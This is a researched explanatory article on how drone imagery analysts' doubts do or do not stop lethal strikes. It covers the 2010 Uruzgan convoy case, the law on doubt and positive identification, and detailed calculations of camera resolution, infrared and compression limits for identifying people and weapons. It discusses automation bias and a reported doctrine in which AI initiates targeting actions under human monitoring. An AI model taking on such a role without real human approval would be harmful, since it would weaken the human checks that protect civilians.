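# Analysts' doubts about drone imagery as a check on lethal strikes

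## Who reads drone video and how a doubt can stop a strike

Armed forces use drones to watch people, vehicles and buildings, sometimes for many hours, before they decide whether to attack. The aircraft send back full-motion video, which is continuous footage in daylight colour or infrared. Imagery analysts tell the drone's crew and the commanders what they can make out in it, but often they cannot be sure. A thin dark object may be a rifle or a spade, and a short figure beside a car may be a child. An analyst who voices such a doubt can delay or stop a strike. But in several documented cases since 2010, colleagues reworded the doubt, failed to pass it on or overruled it, and civilians died.

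One of those cases began early on 21 February 2010 in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, where a US Predator drone was following three vehicles. At 0534, according to the timed account in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the drone's pilot and camera operator both thought they saw a man with a rifle. Analysts watching the same video at another base mentioned "a possible weapon" in a chat message, which the pilot passed on by radio as a "possible weapon, read back possible rifle". At 0536 the analysts typed that at least one child was near one of the vehicles, and a minute later that the child was helping the men load it. The crew was much less receptive to these messages than to the one about a weapon. A US helicopter later fired on the convoy and killed up to 23 civilians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian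 deaths*.

### From the aircraft to the commander

The US Air Force spreads the work of a drone patrol over several places. A small crew near the battlefield launches and lands the aircraft, and another crew, usually in the United States, flies it by satellite link in between. According to Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities*, three people from this second crew sit in the ground control station: the pilot, the sensor operator, who works the cameras, and the mission intelligence coordinator, who connects the crew with intelligence staff elsewhere.

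More people watch the video than fly the aircraft. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area for 24 hours* (2015) lists 30 people in the full-motion video crew, compared with 10 pilots and 10 sensor operators at mission control. These analysts, some of them private contractors, work from several intelligence hubs and pass on whatever they find noteworthy. Those who report to a crew during an operation are called screeners, and they usually report by text chat. According to CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*, the Uruzgan screeners were in Florida and the crew was in Nevada. A crew member reads the chat message, and the pilot decides whether to repeat it over the radio.

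The radio call goes to a military air controller, who is with the ground unit or at a command post nearby and links the drone crew to the ground force commander. In many of the strikes on the public record, the commander has the authority to approve the attack. The commander in Uruzgan was seven miles from the vehicles and could not see them, so he relied mainly on what others told him about the convoy. Two command posts backed him. Their officers are supposed to analyse what the drone crew reports and complete a long series of checklists before they authorise an attack. Regional headquarters also employed specialists in limiting civilian harm. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) describes an early 2025 memo in which US Central Command warned that cutting these specialists would raise the risk of misidentifying targets.

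Almost anyone in this chain may speak up, and analysts can be blunt. In a 2015 newspaper interview quoted by CorpWatch, an Air Force lieutenant said that when a woman and a child come into view, he and his colleagues might tell troops, "Call off the strike right now." But analysts cannot stop a strike themselves. Only the commander can, by withholding approval, or whoever controls the weapon, by refusing to fire. The helicopter crew over Uruzgan stopped shooting when it saw brightly coloured clothing that suggested women and children, though too late for most of the victims. The crew could act on its own doubt, while a screener's doubt that morning had to be passed to the drone crew, then to the air controller and then to the commander.

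The US Army keeps these people closer together. In *The Disposition of Drones*, published in Places Journal, the artist Hillary Mushkin describes watching crews train on the Gray Eagle, a successor to the Predator, at the Army's drone school in Arizona. She reports that operators work in pairs near the fighting, imagery analysts share a room with the commanders, and the ground troops, whom the operators call "customers", can take over the camera. An analyst in that room can tell the commander directly that the picture is unclear. The number of handovers therefore depends on how a service organises its people, as does the value of having many viewers. James Gonzalez, a former Air Force sensor operator, told Coffee or Die that "multiple eyes" had watched every engagement he took part in, but extra viewers add protection only if they judge the picture for themselves and can make the others listen.

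### What "possible", "probable" and "positive identification" permit

Screeners qualify their reports with words such as "possible", and a listener who drops the qualifier changes the meaning. "Possible" ordinarily sets no minimum likelihood. A possible rifle is a reason to keep the camera on the man and look for other kinds of evidence. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (Voss, 2025), a study of intelligence and international humanitarian law, gives the example of a blurry image that prompts a request for electronic intelligence from the same coordinates.

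Under the analytic standards of the US intelligence agencies, analysts may call an event "likely" or "probable" when they put its chance at only 55 per cent. At that level, nine out of every twenty objects judged to be "probable" weapons would turn out to be something else. The standards also distinguish the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgement, but Voss observes that analysts sometimes mix the two. A commander who has never seen the scale could easily think "probable" means a much higher chance.

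Commanders and crews use the term positive identification, which in US practice means reasonable certainty that a target is a lawful military target. The standard has no set percentage. It requires more than recognizing an object, because a man carrying a rifle may be guarding his own fields. A screener can therefore be right about the weapon while the commander still lacks positive identification. Even with positive identification, the commander must weigh the expected harm to civilians nearby and take precautions to reduce it. The Department of Defense revised its method for estimating collateral damage to make clear that the analyst who does the estimate is not primarily responsible for positive identification. One of Mushkin's sources told her that troops who lose sight of a target, even for a moment, must identify the person again before they shoot.

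In 2022 the Pentagon acknowledged that its operations and intelligence staffs used different terms for certainty, and it ordered them to agree on common ones. Common terms would help, but they cannot remove the difficulty Voss describes, which is that people handle evidence of uncertain accuracy badly and tend to accept or reject it whole. Psychologists of intelligence call this shortcut the "best guess" strategy, and it leads people to treat a "possible rifle" as a rifle or drop it from the discussion.

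### The legal rule on doubt

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, deals with doubt in three places. Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must consider that person a civilian. Article 52(3) covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. In its 1987 commentary, which Voss quotes, the International Committee of the Red Cross adds that even "only slight doubt" obliges them to call for more information. This duty helps a hesitant screener more than the two presumptions do, because even a doubt too weak to make an attack unlawful can require another look, where time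 and equipment allow one.

The United States has never joined the Protocol, which binds 174 states. Just Security's *Expert Q&A* on the 2026 Iran war explains that the Protocol's core targeting rules nevertheless largely reflect customary law, which binds every state. For years the Pentagon did not accept the presumption of civilian status as part of that customary law. Its 2015 Law of War Manual denied that any such legal presumption existed, and in a reservation to NATO targeting doctrine the United States objected that a presumption might demand more certainty than combat allows. A critical post in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series recalls that the Pentagon's lawyers also worried that fighters could exploit the rule by mixing with civilians, putting more civilians at risk.

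The Pentagon changed its position in July 2023. According to the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, the revised Manual describes a "legal duty to presume" that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The same section still allows commanders to attack "even if they have some doubt", if they decide in good faith on the information they have and take feasible precautions to verify the target. A Lawfare article presents the argument that little is likely to change in practice because the previous edition had nearly stated the presumption already.

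In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), Michael Schmitt, a professor of law who had pressed for the revision since 2016, argues that the doubt an attacker may accept depends on what is at stake, with more uncertainty allowed for a more valuable target. He had worked out the idea with an Army lawyer, and *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) criticised treating certainty as a single threshold. Soldiers do receive instructions that sound like thresholds, such as "near certainty" for US counterterrorism strikes and "substantial doubt" in the British manual, but Schmitt's account matches the new American text better than a fixed threshold would. It also means that an analyst cannot know from the picture alone whether a doubt should stop the strike, because the same blurred shape may rule out an attack on a minor target and permit one on an important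 target.

Lawyers judge a commander on the information available at the time. In the Galić judgment of 2003, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a person contemplating an attack could reasonably believe from the information they had. If a screener types a doubt and nobody passes it on, the commander's decision may well still be lawful. Voss puts part of the burden on commanders, who in her view must press for missing answers, including how certain the analyst is and why.

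### The four steps of a doubt

A check, in the sense that matters here, is anything that can stop, delay or change a strike. An analyst's doubt becomes one only if four things happen in turn:

1. Someone who looks at the picture forms the doubt.
2. That person states it, in words that keep the uncertainty.
3. The words reach the person who decides.
4. That person changes the decision, by calling the strike off, waiting or ordering another look.

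The Uruzgan screeners noticed a child and reported it in the chat. But Maj. Gen. Timothy McHale, who led the military investigation, found that the Predator crew had left the ground force commander believing that the vehicles held only armed insurgents, the Los Angeles Times reported.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes, can cause errors at any of these points. A viewer who expects insurgents may see a weapon and feel no doubt. A crew with the same expectation may hear about a child and look for reasons to call the child a teenager. Voss cites research indicating that people do not overcome such biases just by knowing about them, which is a reason not to rely on a warning in a training course.

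Automation bias means accepting a machine's output in place of one's own checking or judgement. It is a particular danger in machine-assisted targeting, where software detects, labels, ranks or proposes targets and a person approves them. A screener watching raw video has to work out what an unidentified shape is, while a person reviewing a labelled target is given an answer and has to find a reason to question it, often with less time.

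Bloomberg reporters read a revision of US joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but has not released, and NDTV published their account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the document, a human initiates actions in today's systems, but in later ones "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The document also cautions against relying too heavily on AI output. A person with doubts can now prevent an action by withholding approval, whereas someone who only monitors would have to interrupt an action already under way.

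### What the public record leaves out

Most of what outsiders know about analysts' doubts comes from strikes that went wrong. Voss notes that intelligence analysis rarely comes up in discussions of legal compliance except after unexpected harm to civilians. When a commander holds fire because a screener saw a child, no one is killed, so there is usually no published inquiry. The lieutenant's "Call off the strike right now" is typical of the accounts of cancelled strikes that do become public. It comes with no date or place, and no document to check it against.

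Failures can also take years to become public. The Pulitzer Center recounts that analysts disagreed about who was in a vehicle before a US strike in Somalia killed a woman and her four-year-old daughter, and that the public learned of the disagreement from a military review reporters obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Video is even harder to get. In July 2026 the Pentagon told a federal judge that it could withhold full-length recordings of its strikes on boats in the Pacific and the Caribbean, although it had posted clips on social media, according to *DOD Says Boat Strike Videos Sought By NYT Are Classified* (Berg, 2026).

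For this reason, the cases cannot show how often a stated doubt stops a strike. That would require counting every stated doubt, including those that led a commander to hold fire and those that a commander overrode before hitting a lawful target. Records of both kinds mostly stay in classified systems. Even a complete count of halted strikes would not show how many of the doubters were right, because a crew that holds fire may have spared a family or let a bomb-maker escape.

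## What drone sensors show, and why a rifle can look like a shovel

Heather Linebaugh was an imagery analyst in the US Air Force's drone programme from 2009 until March 2012, according to her profile on Common Dreams. She wrote in The Guardian (2013) that drone video is not usually clear enough to show whether someone is carrying a weapon, even in perfect light. In her example, the feed is so pixelated that the analyst has to ask, "what if it's a shovel, and not a weapon?" She wrote that she and her fellow analysts felt this confusion constantly and wondered whether they had killed the wrong people because of "a bad image or angle".

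Linebaugh was by then a public critic of the drone programme, as Gizmodo noted. Whatever her opinion of the programme, her claim about the picture follows from simple geometry and military tests of how well people recognise objects, at least for the cameras that Predators carried while she served. It is less true of the best daylight cameras now on sale.

### How much ground one pixel covers

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, and each pixel has a single brightness or colour. Anything much smaller than the patch of ground that one pixel covers blends into its surroundings. The width of that patch, *g*, depends on the straight-line distance to the target *R*, the angle of the camera's view *θ*, and the number of pixels across the frame *N*:

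g = 2R × tan(θ/2) / N

Suppose a drone at 10,000 feet is filming a man 4 km away along the ground, or about 5 km in a straight line. If the camera's view is 1 degree wide, the frame covers 87 metres at that distance, and each of the 640 pixels across it covers about 14 cm. A 90 cm rifle is then less than 7 pixels long, and its barrel is much thinner than one pixel. If the operator zooms in to 0.2 degrees, each pixel covers about 2.7 cm and the rifle is 33 pixels long.

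The Predator's real camera fell between these two cases or close to the worse one, depending on the light. Raytheon's 2005 data sheet, *AN/AAS-52 Multi-Spectral Targeting System*, lists the narrowest view as 0.8 degrees wide in infrared and 0.27 degrees for the daylight television camera. CorpWatch says the Predator's picture was 512 by 480 pixels. The table combines these figures, again for a target 5 km away.

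| View | Width of the scene | Ground per pixel | Length of a 90 cm rifle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative, 1 degree, 640 pixels | 87 m | 13.6 cm | 6.6 pixels |
| Illustrative, 0.2 degrees, 640 pixels | 17 m | 2.7 cm | 33 pixels |
| Predator infrared, 0.8 degrees, 512 pixels | 70 m | 13.6 cm | 6.6 pixels |
| Predator daylight, 0.27 degrees, 512 pixels | 24 m | 4.6 cm | 20 pixels |

The data sheet also lists an electronic zoom of up to four times, but that only enlarges the pixels the camera already has. The figures in the table are best cases, because the lens, the aircraft's vibration, haze and moving air all smear the light from a small object across neighbouring pixels. When the father of a US soldier killed by a Predator strike in Afghanistan in April 2011 saw the video, he told a reporter that he could make out only "three blobs in really dark shadows" and could not tell that they were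 human beings.

### How much detail a viewer needs

Engineers have measured how much detail viewers need to make out a target since the 1950s, when a US Army researcher named Johnson tested how well people could see military vehicles through viewing devices. According to a later paper by Leachtenauer, Johnson moved a target away until observers could only just identify it (as an M-48 tank, for example), recognise its type (a tank and not a truck) or detect it at all. He then put a pattern of stripes in the same view and made the stripes finer until observers could only just separate them. The number of these stripes that would fit across the target measured the detail each task required.

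The Johnson criteria measure resolution in line pairs, each made up of one dark stripe and one light one. In the version Leachtenauer reports, an observer needs 1 line pair across the target's smallest dimension to detect it, 4 to recognise it and 6.4 to identify it. Since a line pair takes up at least two pixels, identification needs about 13 pixels. For a tank 2.3 metres high, that means 18 cm a pixel, so an observer using the Predator's infrared camera could in principle have identified a tank from 5 km.

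A drone camera can detect an object from much farther away than it can identify it, so an analyst can be certain that something is there and have no idea what it is. An old briefing slide, the Federation of American Scientists' *Ultra-Narrow FOV Sensor Performance*, gives a detection range of 17.6 km for a drone camera's narrowest view, but an identification range of only 4.5 km. The ranges would change with the size of the target, but over the 13 km in between, a crew could follow an object without being able to tell what it was.

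Johnson worked with vehicles, and *Human recognition of infrared images II* (Sanders and Currin, 1991) points out that he used only a limited number of objects. After 2001 armies needed to know about people and the things they carry. *Probability of identification of small hand-held objects for electro-optic forward-looking infrared systems* (Moyer, Hixson and colleagues, 2006) describes two experiments by the US Army's night-vision laboratory at Fort Belvoir, Virginia. The researchers photographed 12 objects that people hold in one hand, from harmless to potentially lethal, at 12 angles in visible light and two infrared bands. In one experiment they blurred the pictures step by step to find the point at which observers named the object correctly half the time. In the other they also reduced the number of pixels, to imitate distance, and compared the observers' answers with the range the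 laboratory's computer model had predicted.

*Infrared detection, recognition and identification of handheld objects* (Adomeit, 2012) describes a test closer to Linebaugh's question about the shovel. Adomeit used an infrared camera at four distances to film a person holding 13 different objects in front of the chest, including an AK-47, an axe and a shovel. He then asked 17 observers to choose the right object from the list, with no time limit. He distinguished three tasks: seeing that the person is carrying something, telling a weapon from civilian equipment, and naming the object. Based on the results, he proposed that observers need 2.5, 3.5 and 5 line pairs respectively, over a critical size of 24 cm. At two pixels per line pair, each pixel can cover at most 4.8 cm, 3.4 cm and 2.4 cm of the object.

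These limits, compared with the figures in the table, support Linebaugh's account. At 5 km, the Predator's infrared camera, with nearly 14 cm a pixel, was too coarse to show reliably even that a man was carrying something. The daylight camera, at 4.6 cm a pixel, could just about show that, but not whether the object was a weapon. It had to be within about 3.7 km of the man to tell a weapon from a tool, and within 2.6 km to name the object. A Predator at 10,000 feet is farther away than that even when it is directly overhead. The comparison is rough because Adomeit calls his values preliminary and says they need refining for other angles, other ways of carrying an object, and movement. The values also come from infrared pictures, so they may be too strict or too lenient for daylight television.

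The laboratory at Fort Belvoir also tested whether people could tell who was carrying the object. The test, described in *New Target Acquisition Task for Contemporary Operating Environments* (Boettcher, Leonard and colleagues, 2010), used nine kinds of person in three groups: friendly soldiers, combatants and civilians. The props were chosen to be easy to confuse. A labourer held a shovel the way an insurgent held an AK-47, or carried a stack of pipes on his shoulder the way the insurgent carried a rocket launcher. A reporter had a camera on his shoulder or a microphone boom in his hands, and a local inhabitant held a broom or a walking stick.

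Seven men of average build took turns playing the roles on a grassy field in Maryland, by day and by night, while five cameras recorded them at the same time. Each man walked in a small square for ten seconds to show his front, back and both sides. The researchers then blurred the clips to different degrees and asked observers, most of them serving military personnel, which of the nine roles they were seeing. For most of the cameras, observers first had to score at least 95 per cent on a training test that used the same costumes and props.

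Boettcher and colleagues expressed the results as a difficulty value, V50, which is the amount of usable detail (V) at which observers succeed half the time after a correction for lucky guesses. The chance of success at any other level of detail follows a curve:

P = (V/V50)^β / (1 + (V/V50)^β), where β = 1.51 + 0.24 × (V/V50)

When correct guesses are counted, observers at V50 pick the right person about 51 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent if they simply guessed among nine people. From there, doubling the camera's distance with nothing else changed halves V and lowers the share of right answers to about 30 per cent. Doubling the detail raises it only to about 74 per cent. The researchers set the ceiling at 90 per cent because, in their experience, even expert observers do not usually do better, however good the picture.

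For moving clips in daylight, the difficulty was 12 with the visible-light camera and 16 with the long-wave infrared camera. For still pictures from the same infrared camera, it was 63, almost four times as high. Across the cameras that the researchers tested with both stills and clips, stills needed about two to five times as much detail. The clips probably had an advantage partly because they showed the man from all sides, while each still showed only one. Either way, the result supports an analyst who asks to keep watching, because a few more seconds of video can help as much as moving the camera several times closer.

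These scores do not measure how often analysts mistake labourers for insurgents, because they also count errors that would matter much less in combat, such as taking a US Marine for a US soldier. In other respects the test was easier than the job. Observers saw only one person at a time, knew that the answer was one of nine people they had just studied, and could take as long as they liked. Real analysts have no such list of possible answers. In Gaza in 2024, for example, drone operators mistook a bag for a gun.

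### What an infrared picture leaves out

At night, crews rely on infrared cameras, which record the heat that surfaces give off and show differences in temperature as shades of grey. A person is usually warmer or cooler than the ground, so their outline, size and movements are visible even in complete darkness. A vehicle with a warm engine also stands out.

Thermal imagery loses colour and most markings, such as the pattern on a uniform or the writing on a van, because ink and dye barely change the temperature of a surface. From a drone's distance, faces look like smooth patches, and viewers can judge age only from height, build and gait. Colour finally alerted the helicopter crew over Uruzgan to the women in the convoy. In the recording that CorpWatch quotes, one of the drone's crew protested afterwards that at every stop the passengers had appeared to be "all wearing all black".

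A carried object is even harder to identify. It shows up only if its temperature differs from the body or ground behind it, and after an hour in the same night air, a steel barrel and a wooden handle may both appear as thin lines of the same shade. By day, metal can reflect the sun. Boettcher and colleagues found that these reflections turned small parts of some targets pure white in one of their thermal bands, erasing the detail there.

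For the long-wave camera, the thermal contrast between the actors and the field was 3.7 degrees Celsius at night and 2.4 by day, but observers did not find the people easier to identify at night. The difficulty value rose from 16 by day to 24 at night, or to 18 after the researchers adjusted for contrasts that their model could not handle well. A strong contrast helps an observer see a person against the background, but it does not help them tell a shovel from a rifle. Short-wave infrared cameras, which mostly record reflected light just beyond what the eye can see, did better, with values of 11 by day and 13 at night.

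Thermal cameras also face an optical limit that more pixels cannot remove. Light spreads slightly as it passes through a lens, and longer wavelengths spread more. The finest stripe spacing that a lens can separate is roughly the wavelength times the distance, divided by the width of the lens. For a lens 15 cm across and a target 5 km away, that is 1.8 cm in green light but 13 cm in mid-wave infrared, at a wavelength of 4 micrometres. On Adomeit's figures, an observer needs to separate stripes spaced 9.6 cm apart to see that a person is carrying something, and 4.8 cm apart to name it. An observer using the thermal camera in this example could do neither, and would need a lens at least 42 cm wide to name the object.

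### Camera angle and the narrow view

Linebaugh complained about the angle as well as the image. A drone's camera looks down on people, and the steeper the angle, the shorter they appear. In the earlier example, the camera points about 37 degrees below the horizontal. An adult 1.75 metres tall then appears 1.4 metres tall, and a child of 1.2 metres appears a little under 1 metre tall. With 14 cm pixels, the adult is 10 pixels tall and the child 7. If the drone is more directly overhead, looking down at 70 degrees from the same distance, the adult is about 4.4 pixels tall and the child 3. An analyst who types "possible child" may be relying on a difference of one or two pixels, and a colleague who answers that it looks like a teenager has no better evidence.

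The same foreshortening affects a rifle. If it points 30 degrees away from the line of sight, it appears half its real length, and if it points straight at the camera, it appears as a dot. A man who turns as he walks briefly shows the rifle's full length, which may be another reason moving clips were so much easier than stills in the Army's test. Roofs, trees and walls hide some things from every angle a drone can take. After the Uruzgan strike, someone on the recording suggested that the women and children might have stayed in the vehicles when the convoy stopped.

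Operators can zoom in to resolve a doubt, but they then see less of the surroundings. CorpWatch calls the narrow view a "soda straw" because a camera operator can read a licence plate but not see much else at the same time. At 5 km, the Predator's narrowest daylight view is 24 metres wide, about the size of a courtyard. While the operator examines the object in one man's hands, a second man with a shovel, or the ditch both men are digging, may be out of frame. Zooming out to 1 degree shows over three times the width, but the object is again too blurred to identify.

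Drone crews can get around some of these limits by talking to the people on the screen. A US border official told a newspaper that his Predator crews can see Border Patrol agents but not their uniforms, so they radio the agents and ask them to wave. Crews can't do this with strangers, so the method helps them recognise their own side but not tell a civilian from an enemy.

### What happens to the picture on the way

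Analysts see a poorer picture than the drone's camera takes, because the drone has to send it by satellite. According to CorpWatch, early Predators could transmit 1 to 3 megabits a second, and Reapers, their larger successors, no more than 10. Uncompressed colour video of 512 by 480 pixels at 30 frames a second would need about 177 megabits a second. Software on a Predator must therefore discard at least 98 per cent of the data before sending it.

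Video compression reduces the amount of data mainly by recording how each frame differs from the one before and by dropping fine, low-contrast detail. Common methods work on small square blocks, often 8 pixels wide. At 14 cm a pixel, one block covers more than a metre, enough for a man's chest, his arms and whatever he is holding. If the software simplifies that block, a faint line 6 pixels long may disappear or turn into a short dark bar, and the analyst cannot tell whether the bar came from the scene or the compression.

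An operator can also save data by sending fewer frames a second. A study published by SPIE, the optics society, tested how this affected nine viewers, who had to detect or identify a small moving shape in 288 ten-second clips. They did significantly worse below 10 frames a second. The shapes were artificial "bugs" with very low contrast, so the threshold may differ for footage of people, but a slow feed would still take away some of the benefit of movement that Boettcher and colleagues measured.

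The picture also arrives late. A radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to go up to a high-orbit communications satellite and down again, and compression, decompression and ground relays add to that. If the delay totalled two seconds, for example, a car at 50 km/h would move 28 metres in that time, more than the full width of the Predator's narrowest daylight view at 5 km.

If the crew fires, the missile's flight adds much more. At an assumed average speed of 300 metres a second, a missile takes about 17 seconds to cover 5 km, and the car travels another 230 metres. The crew can steer the missile to follow the car. GQ's *Confessions of a Drone Warrior* (2013) explains that after the pilot fires a Hellfire missile, the sensor operator guides it to the target with a laser. But in the same time, a child walking at a little over a metre a second can cover 20 metres and come out of a doorway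 that was empty when the pilot fired.

The sensor operator might still steer the missile away if it has enough time left to turn. A screener on another base has much less chance of helping, because they see the child two seconds late and must then type a message and wait for someone in the crew to read it and act. If that takes 15 seconds, the missile has already hit. So people outside the ground control station usually have to raise their doubts with the crew before the launch.

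### Long watches

Attention also declines over time. In experiments for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a moving pointer for occasional double jumps, and within half an hour they were missing more of them. A screener's task is similar, because nearly everything on the screen is routine and the rare exception lasts a moment. In the Army's perception tests, Boettcher and colleagues showed clips of less than ten seconds, encouraged observers to take breaks and divided up the material to limit fatigue, so their results describe viewers who were not tired.

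A tired analyst may miss the moment when a man turns and the object in his hands is fully visible. Poor video also leads people to see things that are not there. CorpWatch cites a 1960s study by Pierre Sprey for the aircraft maker Grumman, in which observers watching aerial video reported up to five times more false objects than observers using the naked eye. Video has improved greatly since then, and the ratio may be much lower today. False sightings still matter, because an analyst who mistakes a blur for a rifle feels no doubt and so has none to report.

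Shifts limit fatigue, but they leave each analyst having seen only part of the footage. An analyst who comes on duty at noon may inherit a label, such as "armed man", that someone else applied at nine. To check it, the new analyst has to find the earlier footage, which depends on the location data attached to the video. In March 2013 the Pentagon's communications agency examined a week of data from 80 surveillance aircraft, many of them drones, and found that only two in three supplied location data. Predators and Reapers with analogue video sent a complete set of location data only once every two to four seconds. Even good equipment could be wrong by up to 20 metres unless a skilled operator corrected it, which is enough to confuse one man with another in a busy street.

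Even with time and equipment, checking a target takes many people. CorpWatch quotes a 2015 thesis by Patrick Coffman, a Marine captain, who described an operation in western Afghanistan where it took 30 analysts to accurately identify one target in an area of two city blocks.

### What newer cameras have improved

The US Air Force retired the Predator in March 2018, and most of the older sensor turrets went with it, according to Teal Group (2019), a defence market research firm. The Reaper carries a later turret, the MTS-B. CorpWatch compares the cameras on a scale of video quality. Analysts can tell a man from a woman or child at a score of 8, and can follow a person who is firing an assault rifle at 8.5. The first Predators scored 5. The MTS-B and a similar turret on piloted aircraft score close to 8, which is below the level needed to follow someone firing a rifle.

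Part of the improvement in drone lenses only makes up for greater distance. Teal Group notes that the MTS-B has longer lenses because the Reaper flies much higher than the Predator did. Doubling the distance doubles the width of ground that each pixel covers, so a lens with twice the magnification only restores the original level of detail. Flying higher keeps the crew safer and lets them watch for longer without being detected from the ground, but the analyst still can't see a man's hands any more clearly.

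Turrets now on the market can resolve finer detail. L3Harris lists its *WESCAM MX-25D*, designed for very high altitudes, as having a view as narrow as 0.2 degrees at 1080p, which normally means 1,920 pixels across. If the angle refers to the width of the frame, one pixel covers less than 1 cm at 5 km and about 1.8 cm at 10 km, finer than Adomeit's limit for naming an object. On a clear day, a camera like this should often show whether a man is holding a shovel. If Linebaugh's complaint is read as one about resolution, it no longer applies to this camera.

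At such fine resolutions, the lens and the air limit how much detail a camera can capture. The turret is about 65 cm wide and can hold up to nine sensors, so none of its thermal cameras is likely to have the 42 cm lens needed to identify a handheld object from 5 km. Thermal images at night will therefore remain much poorer than daylight ones. Moving air degrades the images from every long-range camera, most of all when the camera is pointed along the ground, and engineers are trying to correct this with software. SPIE abstracts describe an Army test of several such programs, in which observers tried to identify weapons in footage of people holding objects, before and after the correction.

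Other software labels the objects in the video. Its accuracy is a separate matter from the camera's, but it works from the same pixels as the analyst, with only the detail that the lens and compression have preserved.

A sharper camera also has a narrower view. With a 0.2-degree field of view, the frame is 17 metres wide at 5 km, so an operator checking whether an object is a shovel or a rifle has to stop watching the surrounding area. Extra pixels don't help when people are inside a car, because the roof hides them.

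## Afghanistan 2010 and 2011: doubts that were reworded or never passed on

On 21 February 2010, US forces in Uruzgan destroyed three vehicles whose passengers included shopkeepers, students, men hoping to find work in Iran and parents taking children to visit relatives. Most were Hazaras, a minority whom the Taliban had long persecuted, and they were driving together at night for safety. A Predator crew and its screeners watched them for more than three and a half hours. The screeners reported children within the first half hour, and later reported that the vehicles were leaving the area. The ground side heard about the children in weaker terms than the screeners had used, and never heard that the vehicles were leaving.

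Outsiders know this because Maj. Gen. McHale's investigators collected more than 2,000 pages of interviews, maps and transcripts, which the US military released in May 2011 after a court challenge. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, the first part of a study by the geographer Derek Gregory, describes the file and its gaps. The military did not release the drone's video or a log of the chat. The screeners' messages survive mostly because a senior intelligence NCO read them aloud from a printout during an interview. The file contains no testimony from the sensor operators, and McHale's team did not interview the mission intelligence coordinator, who read the screeners' messages to the rest of the crew.

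### A verdict before the drone arrived

At about 0300 helicopters landed a 12-man US Special Forces team and 50 Afghan police and soldiers near the village of Khod. They had come to search for a bomb factory, but their orders did not let them start until 0615. While they waited, their radios picked up Taliban messages calling fighters together for an attack. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020) reports that at 0454 the crew of an AC-130 gunship found three vehicles five or six kilometres to the north. The team's air controller replied at once that the vehicles were "bad" and that he would have to work on "trying to get enough to engage".

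Holder (2021) points out in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* that the only connection between the vehicles and the radio messages was that both were in the same area. Holder wrote the study for Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons. By 0503 the air controller was "pretty sure" that the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force, already allowed a strike.

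He first asked the gunship to fire ahead of the vehicles to block their way. Its commander could see only hot spots in his infrared picture, and he asked whether the Predator could look at the people first. Gregory regards this as reluctance to fire. Holder thinks the request served to justify more force, because the air controller then put off the warning fire and said he would "really like to take out those trucks". Gregory may be right about the gunship's commander and Holder about the air controller. Either way, the request delayed the firing and gave the drone crew the job of finding weapons.

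The Predator crew had one of the vehicles in view by 0509. In his first report the pilot described "definite tactical movement", a phrase that counted towards a finding of hostile intent. He later told McHale he meant that the people were not moving at random, whereas he would expect "normal civilians" to do so.

The ground force commander could not check any of this because his team had left behind the portable receiver that would have shown him the video and the chat. He thought it impractical on a mission with small all-terrain vehicles. The drone crew did not know that he could not see the video. He was still more cautious than the men advising him. At 0522 the air controller passed on the commander's view that the current rules of engagement "don't fit", because the vehicles were far away and nobody had identified weapons.

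The crew kept looking, and at 0529 the pilot explained the lack of visible rifles by saying that men in the area had taken to hiding them under their clothes. He later told McHale that the crew had seen long, cylindrical objects perhaps 200 times. He then said it had seen about 30 weapons, and finally that the screeners had definitely reported one or two. McHale counted three positive identifications in all. But at 0536 a command post in Kandahar logged a report from the ground force commander that the drone had positively identified 43 to 55 people "carrying weapons". Searchers found no weapons in the wreckage.

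### From "child" to "adolescent"

The screeners' first message about a child, also at 0536, did not include the word "possible". The senior screener, a contractor, told investigators that she had to be "100 per cent OK" with an assessment before making it because the Air Force could complain to her employer. The crew resented this caution when it applied to weapons. The pilot asked why the screeners were so quick to report children when they were so slow to identify a rifle, and added, "Why didn't he say possible child?" The sensor operator swore, demanded a still picture and doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour.

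At 0538 the screeners reported two children beside one of the vehicles, an SUV, and the pilot radioed the air controller that they were calling a "possible rifle" and "two possible children". The pilot told McHale that he added "possible" whenever a screener called something and the crew was not sure. This caution is understandable, but it hid the disagreement between the screeners and the crew. The screeners had qualified only the weapon, and the air controller, who heard "possible" for both, had no way of knowing that they had been definite about the children.

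The original wording is somewhat uncertain. The NCO who read the messages into the record later insisted that every such call before the strike had been "possible", but Geographical Imaginations notes that none of the messages he read contained the word.

The children were mentioned again two hours later, while the vehicles were stopped for repairs. By then the sun was up and the crew had begun using the colour camera. The table shows the screeners' reports through the morning, with times and wording from Gregory and Holder.

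| Time | What the screeners reported | What the pilot told the air controller | What the air controller did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0536–0538 | One child, then two children, near the SUV | "Two possible children" | Repeated that the commander meant to keep tracking and then destroy the whole group |
| 0540–0541 | A man helping a child into the SUV | "Potential use of human shields", after the crew saw a scuffle at another vehicle | Told the crew at 0545 that more aircraft were coming |
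| About 0710 | The vehicles seem to be "evading the area" and are too far away to be flanking | Nothing about this assessment | Never learned of it |
| 0738 | 21 men of military age, no women, two children | "Two possible children" | Asked whether they were "teenagers or toddlers" |
| 0738–0739 | Agreed with the crew on "adolescents" | "Potential adolescents", in their "early teens" | Listened to the revised description |
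| 0740 | Only one adolescent | One adolescent | Promised to tell the commander, and said a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was "just as dangerous" |

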